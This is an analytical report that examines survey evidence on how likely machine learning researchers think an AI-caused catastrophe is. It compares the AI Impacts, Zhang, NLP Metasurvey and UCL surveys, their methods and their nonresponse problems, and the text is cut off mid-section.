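# What machine learning researchers who stay silent on AI risk believe about catastrophe: the survey evidence

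## The question and the surveys that bear on it

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, while others regard the idea as a distraction or a fantasy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization. In May 2023, many prominent scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites public estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, or "P(doom)" in the field's slang. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of machine learning, puts it at effectively zero.

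Most machine learning researchers have taken no public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. This report calls them quiet researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys of the field. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in a single year at six leading AI venues. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these people have signed an open letter, written an essay or argued on a stage about extinction, but almost certainly only a small minority have.

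The teams that have surveyed the field disagree about what researchers who stay silent on AI risk believe. In *FAQ*, a defense of the AI Impacts methods, Grace (2025) says the results refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam uses a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London (UCL) to conclude that they are mostly not concerned.

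### What silence could mean

A researcher might stay silent about AI risk because they have considered the arguments, found them weak, and see no reason to spend time rebutting them. In an anonymous survey, such a researcher should put the probability of catastrophe at 0% or a tiny fraction of a percent, give much the same answer however the question is worded, and report having thought about the subject.

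Researchers who stay silent could instead be worried. They may think catastrophe has a real chance of happening but keep that from colleagues or employers, or feel that saying so is someone else's job. If so, the probabilities they give in an anonymous survey should be well above zero and change little when the question is reworded, and they should want somebody to act on the risk.

Or the researcher may have no settled view because they have rarely discussed the subject. Such a person should report having thought little about it and choose "insufficiently informed" if the survey offers that option. If the survey requires a number, they will make one up on the spot, probably a round one, and could give a different number if the question were worded differently or asked on another day.

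A single survey answer rarely shows which kind of researcher gave it. Someone who answers 5% may have believed it for years or made it up on the spot, and someone who answers 0% may have considered the risk and rejected it or given it little thought. Telling them apart requires other evidence: how much answers change with the question's wording, how much thought respondents report giving the subject, whether their priorities match their probabilities, and who responded. The field presumably includes all of these kinds of researcher, so the dispute is about their proportions.

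### Reading the numbers

Suppose that ten researchers give the probability, in percent, that AI will cause human extinction, and that their answers (invented here) are:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 7, 10, 20, 50

Each of these answers is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something. It isn't calculated from past cases, since there are none. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which is 5% here. The mean is the total divided by ten, which is 10%.

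If the most worried person had written 90 instead of 50, the mean would rise to 14% but the median would stay at 5%, because the median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers. A mean well above the median is therefore a sign that a minority gave high numbers. The share of people at or above some threshold is often more informative. In the original list, three in ten gave 10% or more.

Next, suppose the organizers had written to 80 people. Twelve answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, and two of the twelve skipped the question about extinction. Survey researchers call the 68 who never took part unit nonresponse and the two skips item nonresponse, a term that also covers people who leave before they reach a question. The two skips have a limited effect on the median, which would drop from 5% to 3.5% if both people would have written 0. The 68 could have a much larger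 effect. If they think like the ten who answered, the median for the whole group is 5%, but if they would all have written 0, it is 0%. We can't tell from the ten answers which is true. Nonresponse bias is the error that results when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, is an example of unit nonresponse. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she ignored her AI Impacts invitation because she generally does not answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. That reason has no obvious link to her opinion of the risk, but she suspected that a sample collected this way leans toward junior people and people keen to have their voices heard.

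A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or response format when the question concerns the same thing, or nearly so. If the organizers put the question in slightly different words to ten other researchers, picked at random from the same list, the median might come out at 1%. The difference could easily be chance with groups of ten, but with groups of several hundred it would be a framing effect. AI Impacts tests for such effects by giving random subsets of its respondents different versions of a question.

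### What AI Impacts asked

The most-quoted probabilities come from the AI Impacts surveys (the Expert Survey on Progress in AI). A central term in these surveys is high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) adapted this demanding definition from an earlier survey, which only required a machine to do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

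The outcome question asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist", and then asks how positive or negative they expect its overall impact to be "on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and the best is "extremely good", for which the example is human flourishing that grows rapidly. The three in between are on balance bad, roughly neutral and on balance good.

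Four features of this question matter later in this report. Respondents who think such machines will never exist must still imagine them and answer. The question sets no date by which the outcome must occur. Its "e.g." leaves room for disasters other than extinction. In 2023 it was also the only question respondents could not skip, so anyone with no view had to enter five numbers or abandon the survey.

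The three extinction questions share an opening, "What probability do you put on", and an ending, "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ as follows:

- The general version has "future AI advances" in the gap.
- The control version has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" there.
- The century version repeats "future AI advances" and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

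None of the three versions tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The control and century versions each cover part of what the general version covers, so a consistent person could not give either of them a higher probability than the general one. Each respondent sees only one version, chosen at random, so nobody can check whether an individual's answers would be consistent. In 2023 about half got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others. AI Impacts introduced the century version that year. In 2016 it asked only the outcome question.

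"Disempowerment" is also a broad term. Grace acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction and how much was for other outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control of its future. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

### The other surveys

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reused the five outcomes but gave newly contacted researchers a looser definition of the machines, which together had to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The remaining surveys differ more. For the NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to respond to a set of statements.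 One was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly. They could also call the question ill-posed, say they were insufficiently informed, or decline to say, and the AI Impacts outcome question has none of these three options.

Field likewise asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with nine statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and how well they knew various AI safety concepts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) covered a wide range of issues in the UCL survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, because they wanted to learn whether public discussion and technology companies' priorities represent what researchers think.

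| Survey | Year | Population | Number answering | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, by Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 20% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, by Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers at leading language-processing venues | 327 | about 5% |
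| AI Impacts, by Grace and colleagues | 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues, including NeurIPS and ICML | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL survey, by O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | AI researchers | more than 4,000 | 4% |
| Field | published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus doctoral students and AI safety researchers | 111 | about 10% |

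The percentages in the last column measure different things. For 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, so the 15% is an ordinary response rate. Michael and colleagues had no fixed list of people to invite and advertised on mailing lists, on Twitter and at a conference. Their 5% is the share of the 6,323 eligible authors who ended up in the results. Field emailed 1,090 people but also reached some by other routes, so the 10% is an estimate. The 4% for the UCL survey comes from Grace, who gives it while arguing that the AI Impacts methods are stronger.

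Some people counted in the "number answering" column did not answer every question. Many of the 524 people who replied to Zhang and colleagues skipped parts of the form, and the outcome question drew 373 answers even with some recontacted respondents from 2016 included. NeurIPS authors make up a large part of the population in at least five of the seven rows, so the rows are not independent surveys of the field.

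AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results, which Grace described as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from April 2026, still uses AI Impacts figures from 2022 and 2023. The newest available AI Impacts probabilities therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and AI has changed a great deal since.

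### Who counts as quiet

No survey in the table appears to have asked respondents whether they had ever spoken publicly about AI risk. The 2023 AI Impacts team used public data to look up the gender, region, seniority, citations and type of employer of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and checked whether these traits were associated with particular beliefs. It could have searched for signed letters and essays as part of the same procedure, to see who had spoken publicly.

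The NLP Community Metasurvey comes closest to measuring who speaks publicly, through a question about Twitter. Among its respondents, 18% said they routinely posted about research, 58% followed it but seldom posted, and 21% did not use Twitter for research at all. These answers are a poor stand-in for speaking publicly about AI risk, since someone who posts daily about machine translation may never have mentioned extinction. People who post are also probably overrepresented, because 37% of respondents heard of the survey through Twitter.

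That leaves two indirect routes. One relies on public voices being few. O'Donovan and colleagues also start from that premise, describing the public debate as "dominated by a few powerful voices". If so, the median answer in a survey of the whole field should be close to the median among quiet researchers. Suppose that 10% of a sample had spoken publicly and that they gave the 10% highest probabilities. Without them, the median would be the answer at the original 45th percentile. If 18% had spoken publicly, it would be the answer at the 41st. In the invented list above, removing the person who wrote 50 leaves the median at 5% but cuts the mean from 10% to 5.6%. Survey medians are therefore a fairly safe guide to quiet researchers' views, but means and counts of high answers need more caution.

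The other way to identify silent researchers is by how much thought they report having given the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines", with options from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). Respondents at the low end are almost certainly quiet, since someone who can't remember thinking about the subject has presumably not campaigned on it. But many quiet researchers will have thought about it more, because considered dismissal takes thought and worry usually does too. Selecting for low thought therefore excludes many of the people who hold those views in silence, along with the public campaigners. The remaining group leans toward having no settled view because of how it was selected.

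## The case that many quiet researchers give catastrophe a real probability

Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, is the main proponent of the view that worry about AI extends well beyond the famous people who voice it. Grace (2017) began *AI hopes and fears in numbers* by arguing that a good collection of quotes can show that some big names in the field are worried, but not how common the worry is, because readers don't know how many big names there are or which opinions are more likely to be published. Writing to everyone who published at a major conference is a way around this problem.

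When AI Impacts surveyed people who work in AI, thousands gave answers that treat disaster as a real possibility. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that the public could relax if nobody in the field worried about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole long-term future. Given the survey answers, Grace concludes that it was a mistake to assume safety by default and that the concern deserves serious investigation.

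This argument does not require the forecasts to be accurate, and Grace says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. A researcher who answers 10% may be badly wrong about AI, but the answer is still evidence against the claim that researchers see no danger. Grace and colleagues also point out that the answers vary widely, whereas they would cluster near zero if all experts knew of strong evidence that catastrophe was implausible.

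Grace and colleagues go further in the 2025 journal version of their 2023 paper, where they describe concern about existential risk as "widely held within the AI research community" and conclude that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk of extinction or something similar. Showing that a majority holds a view takes much more evidence than showing that some people do.

### The results from 2016 to 2023

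The table gives the probabilities that respondents put on the worst outcomes in the three AI Impacts surveys with published results.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% (559 answers) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 answers) |
| Extinction question, general version | none | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
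| Extinction question, control version | none | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
| Extinction question, century version | none | none | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) |

Grace (2022) kept the 2022 survey as similar to the 2016 one as practical, so the years are fairly comparable. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in every survey, while the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there.

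Between 2016 and 2022, the highest answers rose more than the median did. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, charted each respondent's answer as a column for both years, in order of pessimism. To Grace, the most notable change was "the new big black bar of doom at the end", a block of people who thought an "extremely bad" outcome very likely. By 2023, the mean probability given to that outcome had fallen from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it 10% or more had fallen from 48% to 38%.

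It isn't clear why the figures fell from 2022 to 2023. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the outcome question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who didn't answer in 2022 were less worried than those who did, that year's figures were too high. But many people also left the 2022 survey before the end, which should have inflated the answers to the extinction questions in the same way, yet the means for those questions hardly changed. I would not read much into the fall or the 2022 peak.

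### The 2023 answers in detail

The 2023 outcome question is the best single source on the distribution, since nearly everyone who took the survey answered it. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents put at least 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", that 37.8% put at least 10% on it, and that one in ten put at least 25% on it. Subtracting these figures from one another gives four groups:

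| Probability put on "extremely bad" | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 5% | about 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | about 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

When the results came out in January 2024, the headlines were versions of Scientific American's summary that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure was the median, and the table shows that only about a fifth of respondents gave an answer close to it. Roughly two fifths gave a lower one, and nearly as many gave at least 10%. Because the answers varied so widely, few respondents may hold exactly the view that the headlines attributed to all of them.

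Grace and colleagues do not report how many people gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of exactly zero. In 2023, however, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad", so at most 36% can have put zero on the worst outcome. The true share is lower if anybody put zero on the best outcome alone. Researchers who have considered the risk and rejected it make up at most about two fifths of respondents, even if we count everyone who answered below 5%.

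The extinction questions drew more high answers. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 47% for the general version, 51% for the control version and 41% for the century version. Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 19 percentage points for the general version, which means the 25th and 75th percentile answers were 19 points apart. The 25th percentile can't be above the median of 5%, so the 75th must be between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of those asked this question therefore gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of 19% or more.

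People tend to answer in round numbers, so the two answers are probably 1% and 20%. If so, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, another quarter gave 20% or more, and the two groups' answers differ by a factor of at least twenty. The range is 29 points for the control version, which suggests 1% and 30%, and 19.9 points for the century version, which suggests 0.1% and 20%. It seems that a sizable group of respondents thought extinction very unlikely and a similar number thought it a serious danger.

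Grace uses the different versions of the question to support a minimum figure. The century version covers only part of the general risk, so its median of 5% implies a general risk of at least 5%, which is consistent with the general version's median of 5%. But by the same logic, the control version's median of 10% implies a general risk of at least 10%, and people who were asked the general question gave a median of only 5%. Wording evidently affects these answers, so saying the median is "at least 5%" is safer than giving an exact figure.

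Grace and colleagues found little sign that the worry is confined to one part of the field. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among respondents in universities and among those in industry. It was also 5% for people who had studied in North America and for those who had studied in Europe, but 10% for people who had studied in Asia. Researchers who had published at the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two.

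Seniority makes a modest difference. Among people with at least 10,000 citations, 56.3% gave "extremely bad" a probability of 5% or more, almost the same as in the whole sample. Time in the field matters more than citations. The share was 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% among those with at least ten, and 48.0% among those with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect, which is fair for differences of this size. But because fewer than half of the most experienced group gave 5% or more, their median was below the widely quoted 5%.

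### Optimists who give catastrophe a chance

Most of the people who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more are optimists. A researcher might, for example, give 20% to extremely good outcomes, 40% to on balance good, 20% to neutral, 15% to on balance bad and 5% to extremely bad. That person thinks good outcomes are three times as likely as bad ones, but still sees a one in twenty chance of something like human extinction.

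In the survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call this group "net optimists". Nearly half of them (48.4%) still put at least 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes, which works out to 33% of all respondents. Since 57.8% of all respondents put at least 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes, more than half of the people who did so were net optimists. Similarly, 58.6% of net pessimists put at least 5% on "extremely good" outcomes.

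This combination may help explain why people who give catastrophe a real probability stay quiet. Someone who enjoys working on AI and expects it to go well on balance has no obvious reason to sign an open letter. They may see catastrophe as one of several serious risks of a technology they favor.

It also means that optimism in a survey is weak evidence against concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of those surveyed, 20% were extremely optimistic, 52% were somewhat optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic to some degree. These figures can be consistent with the AI Impacts results, because the researcher in the example above would probably have answered "somewhat optimistic".

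### The lower result from 2019

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2%. The team wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML and recontacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, 84 of whom replied. Across both groups, the other medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral and 10% for on balance bad.

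The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019, and 5% again in 2022 and 2023. This variation makes it hard to treat 5% as a settled fact about the field. Grace and colleagues describe their results as broadly in line with earlier surveys, but note that those surveys differ substantially from each other.

Part of the explanation may be that a median can jump when few people change their minds, because many respondents answer in round numbers such as 0, 1, 5 and 10. In 2023 the median was 5% because 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more. Had that share been 8 points lower, the median would have dropped to the next lower answer, which might well be 2%. But chance would rarely produce an 8-point change in a sample of 373, so if the two surveys had asked people with the same opinions the same question, the 2019 median should almost certainly have been 5% as well.

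Zhang and colleagues gave newly contacted researchers a looser definition of the machines than AI Impacts uses. The looser definition includes less powerful machines, which should seem less dangerous, so it could have lowered the researchers' answers.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the definition mattered, since the people from 2016 had been given the stricter one. They turned each person's five probabilities into a single score, in which 1 stands for "on balance good" and 0 for neutral, and found no significant difference between the two groups. This is weak evidence that the definition didn't matter, because the group with the stricter definition was small and the score is not very sensitive to the worst outcome. If "extremely bad" counts as -2, the natural value on this scale, moving 3 percentage points of probability from neutral to "extremely bad" lowers a person's score by only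 0.06. The average score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that was also not statistically significant, so a modest change in how many people feared the worst could easily go undetected.

The 2019 survey's timing before ChatGPT probably doesn't explain its different median, because the 2016 survey also came before ChatGPT and had a median of 5%. A difference in the research teams' sympathies is also an unlikely explanation, since Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both surveys. Skipped questions are a more plausible one. Only 373 of the 608 respondents across both groups, about 61%, answered this question, and a technical error had left some questions out of some forms. But it is hard to say whether the missing answers would have raised or lowered the median.

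I suspect the definition explains some of the gap and the makeup of the sample explains the rest. Either way, a researcher who answers 2% thinks catastrophe is possible. A median of 2% across the field would still contradict the assumption that nobody in AI is worried, though it would be weaker support for the claim that most researchers see a substantial risk.

### From respondents to quiet researchers

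These figures are not specific to quiet researchers, and the argument applies to that group only because few of the roughly 20,000 authors invited are likely to have spoken publicly about extinction.

Excluding the respondents who have spoken publicly would probably not bring the median in the Grace survey below 5%. Suppose they all put at least 5% on "extremely bad", which is the assumption least favorable to this inference. Removing them would shrink the group at 5% or more and leave the 42.2% below 5% untouched. The median among the remaining respondents would still be at least 5% unless those removed made up more than 15.6% of the whole sample, or about 420 people. That seems far more than the number who have spoken publicly.

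The survey gives a rough upper limit on how many respondents speak publicly about the risk. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and most people who campaign on the subject would presumably say the same. If all of these respondents spoke publicly and put at least 10% on the worst outcome, 53% of the remaining respondents would have given it at least 5%, and 31% at least 10%. The real figures are probably higher, because some people with a particular interest in the subject are quiet, and some who speak publicly, like Yann LeCun, dismiss the risk. Grace notes that people who had hardly thought about the subject also had a median of 5% on the extinction questions.

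I think this step of the argument is strong, because the survey results reflect the views of more than a few campaigners.

The larger gap is between the people who answered and the people who didn't, but nonresponse bias can't mean that nobody in the field sees a danger. About 1,020 of the people who answered the 2023 outcome question put at least 10% on "extremely bad". If everyone who did not answer would have written zero, those 1,020 would still be 5.5% of the 18,459 people AI Impacts reached. Even if they included all of the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject, about 740 quiet researchers would remain who gave catastrophe a chance of at least one in ten.

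The claim about a majority is easier to overturn. Among the people who answered the AI Impacts survey, 57.8% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. For that to be true of more than half of everyone AI Impacts reached, about 49% of the people who did not answer would have to hold the same view. The majority would therefore hold unless the two groups differed by a large amount. Grace considers such a difference implausible because of how AI Impacts recruited people and who replied.

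### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends on the probabilities researchers give in surveys reflecting what they believe. A participant in *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this. The participant argues that researchers will give a number if asked for one in a survey, but that most of them have no state of mind that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe well. On this view, they have a more conservative idea of what counts as knowledge, and may filter out such hypotheses before weighing them.

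A milder version of this worry is that people unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to believe the many people who wrote 10% or 50% also meant next to nothing. This is persuasive about people who have an opinion and express it badly, but the objection from the forum is about people who had no opinion until somebody asked.

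If the objection is right and most of the numbers were improvised, the claim that concern is widely held would not hold, but Grace's narrower conclusion that researchers do not share a firm belief in safety still could. A researcher who makes up 10% on the spot has not been privately worrying about extinction for years, so it would be wrong to count them as secretly concerned. But they are also not confident that AI is safe, since a confident person would have made up a much smaller number.

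The argument also depends on respondents having had something like extinction in mind. Grace and colleagues point out that the median for "extremely bad" is close to the medians for the extinction questions, which might suggest that most people took the phrase to mean extinction or permanent disempowerment. The means are further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general extinction question. Grace also says there is some evidence that literal extinction is a small part of what people fear, since AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues. It is fair to say that respondents gave a probability to catastrophe, but they may not have meant that everyone would die.

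A researcher can give catastrophe a 5% probability without worrying about it, especially if it seems remote or there seems to be nothing to do about it. Grace does treat a substantial probability of disaster as a sign of concern, and most people would be alarmed if engineers gave a new bridge a 5% chance of collapse. Whatever researchers feel, we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether they act and set priorities as though they believed their own numbers.

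Finally, researchers may have become more worried since October 2023, or more relaxed as they have got used to AI. The earlier surveys weakly suggest that news about AI doesn't change the median researcher's estimate of the risk much. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, respondents brought forward the date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

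## The case that catastrophe is a minor concern for most researchers

Researchers who are asked for the probability of human extinction will give an answer about extinction, even if they would never have raised the subject themselves. This is the UCL team's main objection to the AI Impacts surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that such questions treat researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge of the future and don't let them describe the risks in their own terms. The team instead asked people what worries them and let them write whatever they liked.

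O'Donovan and colleagues also think probability surveys hide the uncertainty and disagreement that are normal in science. They cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that those closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. This complaint is only partly fair to AI Impacts, which published figures on how widely the answers varied. Their objection about subject matter is stronger, because asking for more probabilities would not show whether the people who gave them were worried.

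O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their reading, researchers worry mainly about harm from how people deploy AI, and much less about a future superintelligence.

### How the UCL team ran the survey

No list of the world's AI researchers exists, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

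The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The UCL population is broader than the one AI Impacts contacted, as it includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of the final sample said their job mostly involved AI, 71% had a doctorate, and 77% worked in universities or research organizations. Although the survey was only in English, respondents reported working in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%).

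The number of people shrank at each stage:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote something in reply to the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

This is why people cite two different response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. Grace's 4% matches the share whose answers the team analyzed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 14% of the people contacted reached the last question, so the closest comparison is probably 14% against 5.3%.

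### Grace's criticisms

In October 2025 Grace wrote that the UCL survey's methods appeared worse than those of AI Impacts in most relevant ways. Grace objected to the low response rate and said the team did not seem to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, had chosen its own population in a way outsiders could not inspect, and had apparently thrown out 20% of completed surveys.

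The UCL team does not seem to have answered these criticisms directly. In their March 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues mention Grace's piece once, in a footnote that recommends it as an "interesting response" to the choices behind both surveys. But the paper contains information relevant to the criticisms.

The paper explains the rule for selecting authors, which answers most of the complaint about transparency. It also says the team excluded completed surveys from anyone who had not clicked "yes" on a consent form, which would account for the 1,058 missing surveys, about 20% of those completed. It is odd that so many people filled in a whole survey without consenting to it, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to have unusual opinions about extinction.

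Nonresponse is the one criticism of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey that still stands. They note that a similar survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, had a response rate of 8%. This shows that their own rate is ordinary, but a survey with an ordinary rate can still be heavily biased. They accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Unlike AI Impacts in 2023, they report no comparison between respondents and nonrespondents. They also lost about 30% of those who started, though some may only have opened the form.

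These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they probably don't change the rough ranking of the top worries. For existential risk to be the most common worry in the whole population, people who put it first would have to have answered at only about a third the rate of everyone else. Grace thinks people who work on AI safety are, if anything, more eager than others to answer surveys about AI's future.

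### What researchers said worried them most

The open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand after software that sorts text by topic proved unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for answers that fit nowhere else, and allowed up to three per answer. Karanam, who did most of this work over a summer, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team does not report having a second person sort the same answers independently.

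The table gives the eight most common categories, followed by the ones closest to catastrophe and the small group with no worries at all.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals or others using AI to do harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
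| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | Misunderstandings among non-experts |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships and social norms |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from algorithms |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
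| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Nothing | 1.4% | An explicit statement of no concern |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

The headline figure of 3% is rounded from the 3.4%, or about 126 people, whose answers fell under existential risk. That category came sixteenth in the list. The team's sample answer for it was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction".

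The 3.4% figure depends on how the team defined its categories. The team classified one person's answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable under disempowerment. In an AI Impacts survey, that outcome could count toward the extinction questions, which also cover disempowerment. Karanam says the 3% figure gives an incomplete picture because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

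The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. That is an upper limit for these categories, since one answer could fall into several of them, and it includes some worries that have little to do with catastrophe. A few catastrophic fears may also have been counted elsewhere. Most people who mentioned misuse didn't say what kind, so someone afraid of an engineered pandemic could have written "bad actors" and been counted under malicious use.

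Combining related categories also raises the share of answers about other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. At most 12% fell into any of the five categories closest to catastrophe.

### The closed questions

Tech Brew reports that when respondents chose from fixed options, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The UCL team compared these answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% saw more risks. Only 13% of the public saw more benefits, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril* (undated), a summary of a *Nature* article.

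The two groups differed much less about specific harms. From a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This agreement surprised the team, which had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from all over the world, but the team found no substantial differences between the British researchers and the rest.

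In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The survey did not set a date or define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. This result is slightly at odds with the idea that researchers see AI as normal technology, since half of them expect something that most people would not call normal.

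Researchers' worries varied with their belief in AGI. Among people who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who disagreed. Disbelief in AGI can't be the main reason researchers ignore extinction, because about 95% of the people who expected AGI also named something else. But some of the 24% may ignore it because they don't believe in machines powerful enough to cause it.

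About four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Opposing maximum speed is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a later survey favored a slowdown. In the UCL data, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely both to want fast development and to name existential risk or alignment. This is another sign that enthusiasm for AI and fear of it can exist in the same part of the field, though perhaps not in the same people, since only a small minority of this group named existential risk or alignment.

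### Why a top worry is not a probability

Asking people what worries them most shows which worry comes first, but not how likely they think any of the others are or how much the second one worries them.

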